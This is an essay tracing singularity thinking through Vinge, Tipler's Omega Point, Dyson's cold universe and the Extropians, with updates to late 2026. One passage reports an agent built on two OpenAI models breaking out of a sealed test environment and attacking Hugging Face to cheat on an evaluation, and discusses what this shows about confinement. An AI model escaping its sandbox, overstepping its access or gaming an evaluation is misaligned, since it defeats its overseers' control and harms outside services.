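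In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) answered people who asked whether the idea was just a "Rapture of the Nerds". By then, one of his routes to the singularity was "Digital Gaia", in which tiny networked computers fill the world's objects until the physical world seems to wake up. He replied that if this resembled any religion, it was animism, the belief that spirits live in natural things. He saw religious parallels everywhere, because technology had started to touch the deepest questions about mind. His reply is fair but incomplete, because his forecast still includes a date for the end of the human era, and animism has no last days.

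### The future without a singularity

On 15 February 2007 Vinge gave a talk in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. The prospect of a singularity made that almost impossible, so he described what might happen if it never came. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) stresses that he still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

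In the 1993 paper, Vinge describes one way the singularity might not happen. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if no computer could have a mind, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the work of designing it. By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, that the hardware might be good enough but nobody would be able to write the software. He half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would become about a million times more powerful in forty years, but software would improve by only twenty equal steps, one for each doubling.

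In the 2007 talk he listed the signs that would show this was happening:

- Programming would remain a branch of engineering, and projects that tried to exploit more powerful hardware would fail in increasingly spectacular ways.
- Some failures would be so deep that no amount of money could disguise them. A bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point.
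- Customers would stop asking for faster machines that nobody could use properly. Manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's Law would fail without having reached any physical limit.
- Entertainment and data storage would go on improving the longest.

He called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured elderly nerds in the care homes of 2040 asking where the singularity was.

Three longer futures might follow. In one, environmental stress brings back the nuclear standoff and a single "bad afternoon" ends civilisation. In another, a golden age, population falls peacefully and everybody becomes well off. The third is a "Wheel of Time", in which disasters and recoveries follow each other for millennia. Vinge found it more plausible than the golden age. His main remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. He also wanted research into longer lives, even if no superhuman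 mind ever arrived, because people who expected to be around in 500 years would take more care of the future.

The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the talk, also records an exchange about a future in which the singularity does happen. Vinge was not convinced that the machines would wipe people out, because he thought they would be wise enough to keep human beings as a backup. He answered "About four hours" when a questioner asked how long the machines would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it.

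He stood by his dates in the 2003 comments and again in 2010, when friends had started asking whether the singularity was on schedule. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), more than six years before the end of the period he had predicted.

### The forecast in late 2026

The thirty-year period Vinge set in 1993 ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence. He was right that it would not come before 2005, and the later limit of his prediction, the end of 2030, is four years away.

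Some prominent people think the singularity has already come. On a podcast in July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Elon Musk wrote much the same thing. Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson replied that a singularity would also need AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

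The incident supports Vinge's doubts about confinement, since the models got out without being nearly a million times faster than the people confining them. But they got out through a security hole that somebody had left, so the incident doesn't show that they could outwit people who had confined them carefully.

Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that today's systems do not meet Vinge's definition. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so it cannot make itself more intelligent, and the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. They add that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people.

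Riemer and Peter's point about fixed settings is weaker than they suggest, because Good's machine designs a successor rather than rewriting itself. They also grant that models already generate training data and write code that improves the systems around them. Their stronger point is that people still start each round of improvement. Vinge expected the rapid change to begin when greater-than-human minds drove progress, and in late 2026 people still decide what to build next, though with a great deal of help from models.

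The lack of a single scale of intelligence is a problem for Vinge's definition as well. In 2007 and 2010 he spoke of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no system has done that. But a machine could be worse than people at some things and still outperform them at the work that matters most for building better machines.

In Altman's version, change is gradual, people stay in control, and daily life still feels normal. This is close to a soft takeoff, which Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described as a change whose exact beginning and end might be debatable. But Vinge saw superhumanity as the essence of the event, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches".

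Vinge's symptoms of the singularity are easier to check than his definition of it, and the one he proposed in 1998 has clearly appeared. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programming remained a form of engineering, but if the most powerful systems began to behave so unpredictably that people described them in biological terms, the singularity was probably coming. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, adds that programming might turn into training or teaching, and that the new software would waste far more computing power than the worst programs of the day. Today's leading AI systems learn from vast amounts of text, and each new version needs tens of thousands of specialist chips. Demand for hardware has grown enormously, whereas it would have shrunk in the Age of Failed Dreams. But Vinge expected amplified humans to be easier to produce than AI, and AI has advanced much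 faster.

Automation has also reached higher-level work, as Vinge predicted. His 1993 examples were programs for algebra and computer-aided design, which took over the drudgery. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and rewriting very large programs in days or weeks. The sceptics Riemer and Peter think AI will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code.

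The unemployment that Vinge expected to follow is much less certain. In the NASA version he wrote that "we are seeing" the old predictions of true technological unemployment come true. In *Technological Singularity*, the Whole Earth Review version, Vinge (1993) wisely changed this to "we will see". In 1998 he made the test stricter by requiring the unemployment to persist and by not counting jobs that merely moved to new sectors. In the first few years, lasting unemployment and a shift of jobs between sectors can look much the same.

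## Tipler's Omega Point

The two works of physics that Vinge cited on immortality assume opposite fates for the universe. Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that thought could continue forever in a universe that expands and cools. John Barrow and Frank Tipler, in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), worked out what endless thought would require in a universe that collapses. Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, later argued that such a universe would end in God, and that everyone who had ever lived would probably rise from the dead. He called this ending the Omega Point, a name he took from a Jesuit priest.

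### Teilhard and the layer of thought

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French palaeontologist and priest. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the 1930s, but it came out only after his death, in French in 1955 and in English in 1959. He saw evolution as a climb towards greater complexity, from atoms to cells to animals with brains, and believed that consciousness rose with it. In his view, living things form a biosphere around the planet's rocks, and humans, who can think about their own thinking, have added a layer of thought around the biosphere. He called this layer the "noosphere", from the Greek word for mind.

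Teilhard thought that people first spread out across the Earth, but because its surface is limited, they eventually press together and their minds become more closely linked. He expected this to end at the Omega Point, where all minds unite in God without losing their individuality. In his view, Omega already exists, rather than being made by people, and draws evolution towards itself. He identified it with Christ.

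This pull is the weak part of the theory. More complex organisms have appeared over time, but bacteria have done very well without becoming more complex, and natural selection cannot aim at a distant goal. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) concedes that evolutionary biologists have completely rejected purpose in nature. He regrets this and looks for purpose in physics instead.

In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, a paper for a symposium on the theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, Tipler (1989) said that his connection with Teilhard was "more than a mere two words". But he moved the Omega Point from the future of the Earth to the last instant of the universe, and he treated minds as computer programs. He traced his line of research to the Marxist scientist John Bernal rather than to Teilhard, and insisted that nothing in it was supernatural. In a note, he described himself as an atheist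 because no experiment had yet confirmed the theory.

### Infinite thought in a finite time

Tipler defines life as information processing that natural selection preserves, and a person as a program that can pass the Turing test by conversing as well as a human. For life to last forever, processing must continue until the end of time, and the total amount must be infinite. The amount of stored information must also be able to grow without limit, or life would end up repeating itself like Vinge's tape loop. This doesn't require an infinite number of years. Tipler measures the length of a life by the amount of thought in it, so someone who has thought ten times as much as others has lived ten times as long.

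Thinking uses energy. Storing one bit irreversibly takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer running on power P can therefore store at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second, and the maximum total between now and the end of time is proportional to the integral of P/T. If that integral is infinite, the number of thoughts has no limit.

An integral over a finite time can be infinite. Suppose the last two seconds of the universe are divided into stages lasting 1 second, ½ second, ¼ second and so on. If a billion computations take place in each stage, the total is infinite because there are infinitely many stages. Chalmers's speed explosion uses the same arithmetic, but Tipler needs the process to continue to infinity.

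This requires an enormous amount of energy. Each stage is half as long as the one before, so the ratio of power to temperature (P/T) has to double each time. A collapsing universe also gets hotter. If the temperature doubles at each stage, the power has to quadruple, and the energy used per stage doubles, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Tipler gets this energy from the collapse itself. Most collapsing universes shrink unevenly, and spend most of their time expanding in one direction while contracting in the other two. Radiation heats up along the contracting directions and cools along the expanding one, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. If the universe shrank equally in all directions, its radiation would be equally hot in all directions and no engine could run. In 2007 Tipler explained that gravitational energy is negative and, in a closed universe, exactly balances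 all the positive energy. As the universe shrinks to nothing, the gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy can rise without limit.

This works only if all parts of the universe can stay in contact. In most collapsing universes, event horizons form and permanently cut regions off from one another. Tipler points out that nobody could live if one side of their brain could never again signal to the other. A rare class of universes has no event horizons, and all histories in them end at a single point, which he calls the Omega Point. He thinks life would have to bring this about by nudging the collapse so that light can travel all the way round the universe in one direction, then in another, infinitely many times.

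To do that, life must first spread throughout the universe. The philosopher John Leslie describes the plan in his 1995 London Review of Books review of Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). Colonists travel at nine-tenths of the speed of light as simulations in hundred-gram computers, each holding ten thousand people. They must finish spreading before the universe begins to collapse, perhaps a trillion years from now. They then steer the collapse by exploiting chaos, the tendency of small causes to have huge effects. Tipler calculates that a sufficiently well-informed butterfly could control the Earth's position in its orbit half a billion years later. He expected computers to match human intelligence by about 2030, the last year in Vinge's predicted range, and thought the colonists might be machines rather than people.

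Adrian Bowyer, a reader of the review, wrote in to object that steering a chaotic system takes infinitely precise information. His claim is too strong, because finite precision is enough to predict such a system for a limited time. But Tipler's engineers have to make infinitely many corrections, each at a higher speed than the last, so their knowledge must grow without limit.

The infinity itself is the bigger problem. Many physicists expect general relativity to fail at around the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Stages that start at one second long become that short after 144 halvings. If nothing can happen faster, the last two seconds in the example hold about 144 billion computations rather than infinitely many. Tipler knew about this difficulty and remarks in a note that the physicist John Wheeler had a different quantum theory of the Omega Point, in which evolution stops at the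 Planck time and the infinite properties disappear.

### Raising the dead

Tipler's account of the resurrection begins by imagining a program that copies every atom of a city and its inhabitants. The simulated people would think, feel and test their surroundings exactly as the real ones do, and could not discover that they were in a computer. He concludes that they would be alive, and therefore that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a dead person would be that person, alive again. This assumes the pattern view of identity, which holds that people survive wherever their pattern of information continues.

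The minds near the Omega Point would also need to know what to simulate. Light that left the Earth during someone's lifetime is still travelling, and in a universe without horizons all of it eventually reaches the Omega Point. Tipler thinks life there could use it to reconstruct the past in detail. He admits that he ignored the opacity of matter and the way light loses its coherence, so he can't say how much information would survive. Leslie thinks scattering would scramble much of the information.

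Tipler's fallback is to simulate every possible person by brute force. He estimates that human DNA could code for 10^(10^6) possible people, each with a brain that could hold any of 2^(10^15) sets of memories. The product of these numbers has about 300 trillion digits but is finite, so a computer whose capacity grows without limit will eventually be able to run every combination, including everyone who ever lived.

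This would work if the computer existed, but along with each person who had lived, the future minds would produce an immense number of similar people who had not, with memories of things that never happened. The future minds would have no way of telling who had actually lived. Tipler accepts that he would be raising people who never lived, but replies that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everyone who could exist does exist in some branch of reality. The brute-force resurrection therefore depends on a second disputed theory to explain who these extra people are.

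Tipler offers several reasons why such powerful beings would bother to resurrect the dead. Survival near the end would require total knowledge, which includes knowledge of the dead, and cooperation, which usually goes with altruism. If they waited long enough, resurrecting humanity would also take only a tiny share of their computing power. None of these reasons is strong. Leslie observes that engineers who wanted to exploit chaos would do better to move asteroids than to reconstruct dead butterflies. The small share of computing power doesn't show that these beings would be kind, since cruelty would take just as little.

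The new life could be very pleasant. The dead might wake with the memories they had when they died and the bodies they had at twenty, in a world that suited them, with their ancestors and descendants. David Hume had objected that a general resurrection would have to preserve even a porter who was drunk on gin by ten in the morning, and that so many people would require new universes. Tipler answers that there would be room for the porter too. But a human brain stores only about 10^15 bits, enough for roughly a thousand years of experience. After that, people would have to merge with the universal mind, or the Omega Point could guide them to some finished "perfection" and preserve the result. Tipler calls the outcome the beatific vision, though Vinge saw that the person who began such a life might not survive it.

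### Dyson's cold universe

In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) wanted the study of the end of the universe to become a respectable science. He said a closed universe gave him "a feeling of claustrophobia", and worked mainly on one that expands for ever. Like Tipler, he assumed consciousness depends on structure rather than particular materials. Life could then move from flesh to something better suited to the cold, perhaps a cloud of charged dust grains.

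His central assumption is a scaling law. A creature adapted to half the temperature lives half as fast but uses energy at a quarter of the rate, so each thought takes half as much energy. By cooling as the universe does, life could in principle have an unlimited number of thoughts on a fixed store of energy.

But living things also have to get rid of waste heat. The heat they produce falls with the square of their temperature, while the most they can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature they can't radiate heat as fast as they produce it. Dyson's solution is hibernation, in which life stops thinking for long periods but keeps radiating heat. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of energy use then falls as t^(-9/8), so the total energy used is finite. Subjective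 time grows without limit as t^(1/4), doubling whenever the universe becomes sixteen times older. Dyson estimated that sustaining a society as complex as present-day humanity forever would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in eight hours.

Dyson also considered a collapsing universe but, unlike Tipler, concluded that nobody could experience an infinite subjective time in it. They disagree about energy. Under Dyson's scaling law, a mind that heated up quickly enough could have infinitely many thoughts before the end, but it would need infinite energy, which Dyson thought impossible. Tipler thinks the uneven collapse supplies that energy.

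Tipler in turn rejected Dyson's expanding universe, in which signals stretch to longer wavelengths and keeping distant parts of a civilisation in touch takes more and more energy. Isolated groups with limited memories would repeat themselves, which horrified Tipler. Leslie sensibly replies that a pleasure repeated exactly is no worse the second time. Dyson also disliked finite memory, and proposed storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which people could measure ever more precisely as the universe expanded. Such a memory's capacity would grow without limit, though only as the logarithm of time.

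The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman attacked Dyson's scheme in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, after astronomers found that the universe's expansion was speeding up. They show that if a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, the universe has a faint background glow whose temperature never falls. Life can't stay colder than this glow without running refrigerators, so the energy needed for each thought stops falling. The energy within reach is also finite. A little over two trillion years from now, everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will have faded from view.

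Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's scheme would fail even without acceleration. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which will eventually break while nobody is awake to mend it. More fundamentally, a finite system has only a finite number of states, so it can't perform an infinite number of computations unless it reshuffles old data. According to Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that life might be analog rather than digital. That may answer the objection about states, but it doesn't make the background any colder in an accelerating universe. Krauss and Starkman still allow life more than 10^50 years.

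### The prediction that failed

The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed *The Physics of Immortality* in Nature in 1994, under the title "Piety in the Sky". He called the book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience", as Oppy notes in *Colonising the Galaxies*, and said he would have taken its contents for an undergraduate joke. The astronomer Donald York, in *Something to Offend Everyone*, found the book wonderful and well written, though he thought it would annoy both physicists and theologians.

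Calling the theory "pseudoscience" was a little unfair in 1994, because Tipler had made a prediction that astronomers could test. In 1989 he declared that the universe must be closed, meaning that space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere. If such a universe contains only ordinary matter and radiation, gravity eventually stops its expansion and makes it collapse. But in 1998 two teams measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion was accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as the universe grows. With a cosmological constant, even a closed universe can expand for ever.

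Tipler admitted in 2007 that he had expected acceleration only during the collapse, and that his theory would be false if the present acceleration continued for ever. He therefore argued that it could not. His main premise was unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the state of the universe at any time fixes its state at every other time, so that no information is lost. Stephen Hawking had argued that a black hole destroys information if it evaporates completely, as every black hole would in a universe that expanded for ever. Tipler concluded that the universe must collapse before any black hole evaporates completely.

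This argument works only if Hawking was right about black hole evaporation. At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler that many physicists, including Rees, did not accept Hawking's proof. Tipler replied that all the other ways of preserving the information require new laws of physics. That is a reason to take his proposal seriously, but it can't show that the universe will collapse.

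Tipler then had to explain what would stop the acceleration, and he proposed that our descendants would. On his account, the universe accelerates because it contains more matter than antimatter, which keeps the Higgs field, the field that gives particles their mass, from settling into its lowest state. He expected future civilisations to want to convert matter entirely into energy, since fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of its mass. As they use up the matter, the field would settle, the acceleration would stop and the universe would collapse. Dyson had once wondered whether engineers could break open a closed universe to escape such a collapse, whereas Tipler expected them to cause it.

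But in an accelerating universe, our descendants could not travel fast enough to use up all the matter, because they could reach only the region within about 10 billion light years. Tipler therefore concluded that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one for each region of that size, and that each would use up the matter in its own region. In the 1994 book, he had taken our failure to detect aliens as a good sign that there were none, and had expected our descendants to manage the whole universe alone.

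In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), Tipler uses improbability in a similar way. Among all possible closed universes, the ones that end in a single point are infinitely rare. Tipler has already decided that the laws of physics require such an ending, so he takes its rarity as evidence that life must be there to arrange it, whereas most people would expect a different ending. By this stage Ellis's insult fits better than it did in 1994, although Tipler did propose a new test involving passing the radiation left over from the Big Bang through poor conductors. When he extended his programme to miracles in *The Physics of Christianity*, Krauss advised readers to find a book with "either better science, or better theology".

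Recent observations have made recollapse slightly less far-fetched. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how the expansion has changed. In March 2025 its team released results based on nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with other data, they suggested that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has been weakening, which a cosmological constant cannot do.

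The evidence that dark energy is changing is still mixed. The signal came from combining data sets, and a later result moved part of the evidence back towards a constant, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026). Lea (2026) then reported further evidence of change in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. The universe's expansion is still accelerating, according to Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026).

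Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe need not collapse. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible futures, in which dark energy recovers, fades almost to nothing, or becomes negative. Only the last leads to a collapse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fit the observations with a model in which dark energy is negative and the universe collapses. Their best estimate puts the end about 33 billion years after the Big Bang, or some 19 billion years from now. Other versions of their model fit nearly as well, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a "remote possibility".

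DESI has therefore reopened the question of whether the universe will collapse, which seemed settled in 1998, and a collapse would no longer need Tipler's matter-burning engineers. But his theory also requires the collapse to be uneven, free of horizons and controlled by life that has already spread everywhere, and DESI's results don't bear on any of these conditions. A collapse as early as the one in Luu's model would count against the theory, because life would not have time to spread that far. If space is closed at all, it curves so slightly that the far side is more than 400 billion light years away, and even light would cover only a small fraction of that distance in 19 billion years.

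### Whether the Omega Point would be God

Even if Tipler's physics had been correct, it would have shown only that the universe would end in a state of unlimited computation. The claim that this state is God would still need a separate argument.

In 1989 Tipler matched the Omega Point to the traditional attributes of God. Life near the end of the universe would be omnipresent because it would fill the universe, and omnipotent because it would control all matter and energy. It would also know everything there was to know about the physical world. Tipler calls the Omega Point transcendent because it is a boundary of time rather than a moment within it. At the highest level it might have nothing like a human mind, but it could easily run a program to talk to us. By 1994 he was more confident. The Los Angeles Times' *Nonfiction* (1994) quotes his claim that modern physics "requires the God principle".

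Some of these matches are better than others. Control over everything that exists is a reasonable meaning of omnipotence, but this God has it only at the last instant. Tipler also says it could not have spared us our present lives, because logic requires somebody to live them. His claim that this God is good is a prediction about how advanced beings will behave. Tipler's God also depends on creatures like us to bring it about, whereas Teilhard's Omega was there from the start.

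Tipler tried to make the Omega Point a creator as well. He proposed that the quantum state of the universe is the one in which all likely histories end in an Omega Point, so that the end determines everything before it. He admitted he could not prove that any such state exists, even mathematically. He also argued that a universe exists physically if it contains observers who find themselves existing, which would make its existence a matter of logic. Leslie compares this to Bishop Berkeley's doctrine that to exist is to perceive or be perceived, and finds it no more convincing.

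The physics and the theology do not depend on each other. Dyson's *Time Without End* offers a prospect of endless life that does not require God. An atheist could have accepted every equation in Tipler's theory and called the result a very large computer, as Tipler more or less did in 1989, and a believer can hope for resurrection without expecting the universe to collapse. Tipler chose to tie the two together, and he knew the danger. He wrote in 1989 that Aquinas and Newton had based arguments for God on the physics of their day, and that when the physics failed, people began to suspect that there was no God. He thought natural theologians had to take that risk.

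## The Extropians and the first Singularitarians

The Extropians, a group that formed in California in the late 1980s, wanted endless life from technology they hoped to see in their own lifetimes, much sooner than the resurrection Tipler predicted at the end of the universe. Between 1988 and 2001, some of them turned Vinge's forecast into a programme with written principles, an institute and a target date.

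### A magazine and a mailing list

Max More, the philosopher who defined transhumanism in 1990, grew up in Britain as Max O'Connor and chose his new surname as a reminder to keep improving. He moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, and in 1988 he and his friend Tom Bell, who used the name T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. The title was Bell's word for the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. An email list followed in 1991, and an Extropy Institute soon after. A sympathiser's web page, *Extropianism*, explains the movement as a response to doomsayers such as Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply.

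More's Extropian Principles went through several versions. The 1993 text had five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last is an economist's term for order that nobody planned, such as market prices, and many early members were libertarians. In October 2000 a member called Elaine Walker still preferred an older version, partly because she found it easy "to remember and to chant" (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2000).

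Members were particularly interested in three technologies. Cryonics means freezing people once they are legally dead, in the hope that future doctors can repair the damage and treat whatever killed them. Uploading means copying the pattern of a brain into a computer that then runs it. Nanotechnology, as Eric Drexler imagined it, would build things molecule by molecule.

Vinge's argument requires only that something more intelligent than people will exist, which could happen even if cryonics failed and nobody ever copied a brain. In 1998 Vinge agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity, because the design problems would become too complex. Vinge liked uploading because it avoids most of the usual arguments that AI is impossible, but a copied brain that only ran faster would be superhuman only in his weak sense.

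The Extropians combined these ideas because each made the others more believable. A frozen body needs cell-by-cell repair, and in *Engines of Creation* (1986) Drexler had described how molecular machines might do it. Such machines would be very hard to design, but a superintelligence might manage it quickly. Bostrom thought nanotechnology could in turn supply the hardware for a superintelligence. People could also use Vinge's forecast to estimate how long they might have to wait. More was born in 1964, so he would be 66 in 2030, the last year in Vinge's range. People his age could hope to live that long, and older members could hope to be frozen only briefly.

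### The discussion of 1998

Robin Hanson, who was active on the list, thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test anything. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, though not Good, Dyson or Tipler. Vinge answered each one, and a two-week debate on the list followed in September. *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (Hanson, 1998) reports Vinge's warning that his teaching might make him "slow and/or brief", so a short reply from him was not always a concession. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished the discussion in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

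Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger case than Vinge that the future would be unknowable. He argued that people usually imagine the future by changing one thing and leaving the rest of the world as it is, but everything they leave alone has a cause that might no longer apply. Evolution gave people their motives, for example, while a superintelligence could rewrite its own. Societies have rules because many agents with conflicting aims have to deal with each other, and there might be only one superintelligence. Yudkowsky therefore allowed a prediction only if its author could program the argument for it into an AI that started with no human assumptions.

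Yudkowsky (1996) had also tried to say what a superhuman mind would have that people lack. In a post headed *Re: Singularity-worship*, he imagined a mind whose simplest units of thought were as complicated as the most elaborate structures people can put together. It would take in all human knowledge at once, as a person takes in a picture. It would build complicated thoughts out of those units, and a human brain could follow them only by simulating them over billions of years. This is a better argument than Vinge's goldfish analogy because it describes a mechanism.

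Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, replied that such a mind would explore the same truths as everyone else, only faster, and that a broad-minded person with enough time could follow it. He admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong. He may be right in principle, but a forecaster can't use an explanation that takes billions of years to follow.

Other critics argued that people could predict something about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, observed that even insects cope well with human beings. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. None of them understands people, but their instincts amount to a crude model that works for their purposes. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from natural selection might give people a similar model of posthumans. If some kinds of mind spread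 and others don't, most later minds will descend from the ones that spread, whatever they think about. Bostrom, for example, predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would rearrange the world to suit its values, and that its makers would decide what those values were. Anyone who could guess the makers' values would therefore know roughly where the world was heading. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. He argued that planning requires assuming the future is at least partly predictable, because if it really were unknowable, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well.

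The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Physical law also limits what any mind can do. In 1982 two groups of physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

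More and Hanson mostly disputed how fast the change would happen. More had no doubt that people would one day build a machine as intelligent as themselves, but he saw no reason to expect it to quickly produce something much cleverer. He noted that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. A superintelligence would also need money, allies and experiments, all of which take time. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson argued that a one-time fall in the cost of thinking would raise output once but need not make later growth any faster. Better tools had made chip engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because their design problems had also become harder.

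In his replies, Vinge conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that no mind could reach, and fell back on the claim that progress after superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson said this mostly satisfied him and that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that minds beyond our imagination might appear within a billion years, but Vinge expected them within decades, and expected them to transform the world a few years later.

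Vinge reasoned that faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking to matter. Vinge did not argue the point further, but posted a list of outcomes in order of likelihood, with a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second. Hanson conceded that his attempt to hold a focused discussion had failed, because Vinge's concept turned out to mean little more than that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

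The critics had the better argument about unpredictability, because they needed only a few reliable predictions and had them. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of Vinge's 2007 talk, Brand still describes him as expecting a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable". But the critics' predictions don't cover whether human beings will still exist or how they will live, which is what most people would want to know. Only Bostrom's argument could answer that, and only if the machine's makers succeed in giving it the values they intend.

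Hanson also had the stronger argument about timing in 1998, when Vinge offered little beyond an analogy with evolution. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used historical trends to suggest that the economy might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about 150 years. But all his evidence came from a world in which people did the research, so it could not show what would happen if machines did it. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about that online in late 2008.

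Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* now gives the dispute a more exact form. It considers ordinary improvements in AI software that feed back into AI research, with no sudden jump in ability. Progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. If quality less than doubles, Hanson's diminishing returns slow it.

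### The Singularitarians

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians. Yudkowsky (1996) promised to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to show that discussing life after the singularity was futile. He also offered an interim meaning of life, which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

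The essay contains the calculation that Chalmers later called a speed explosion. Hanson objected in 1998 that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without shortening the doubling time of computer hardware to match. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation.

His case for hurrying depended more on ethics than on computing. In the 1996 post he argued that people want most things for the sake of something else, and that a mind which questioned all its goals would look for a goal that justified itself. If such a goal existed, a superhuman mind would find it and act on it, and so would be ethical. If not, human lives had no objective meaning, and he had no ethical objection if the machines ground people up "for spare atoms". Either way, he saw no reason to delay. He warned readers of Hanson's discussion that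 his first allegiance was to the singularity: "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction.

By then Yudkowsky no longer treated the singularity as one author's idea. When Hanson tried to bring the debate back to Vinge's concept, Yudkowsky replied that Vinge had not invented the singularity but had "noticed it", and that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity". Hanson asked why, if so many experts agreed, he could find no coherent analysis of it that had been through editorial review. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) offered "a series of educated guesses" about life after the singularity, a subject he had called futile two years earlier.

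The word "Singularitarian" came from Mark Plus, who had used it for anyone who expected a singularity. Yudkowsky asked him for the word and changed its meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". The work had to rely on technology rather than magic, a distinction Yudkowsky explained as pressing a button versus chanting a spell. Singularitarians also had to be willing to share the fate of everyone else. They could seek godhood, but only if they believed it was available to all. Kurzweil later used the word more loosely.

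The movement began small and rather exclusive. Its mailing list opened on 11 April 1999, and applicants the organiser didn't know could get in by giving "a reason why I should be begging you to join", according to the announcement (1999). The *Singularitarian FAQ* states that life after the singularity is as unknowable as the inside of a black hole, but a few lines later it says that there will be no more pain and that people will live as long as they like. When somebody on the Extropians' list suggested calling the believers "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky (2000) answered, "This is not a cult", and insisted that he had no authority over them.

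More raised a different concern in a conversation with Kurzweil that appeared on Kurzweil's website in 2002. He worried that people would wait passively for the singularity, as some Christians wait for the Rapture, instead of working for the future they wanted. Kurzweil agreed, as his own position required, because the technological trends in his graphs continue only while people keep inventing things. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had made a similar complaint before the 1998 discussion, arguing that if the singularity is both inevitable and impossible to understand, people can do little except wait for it.

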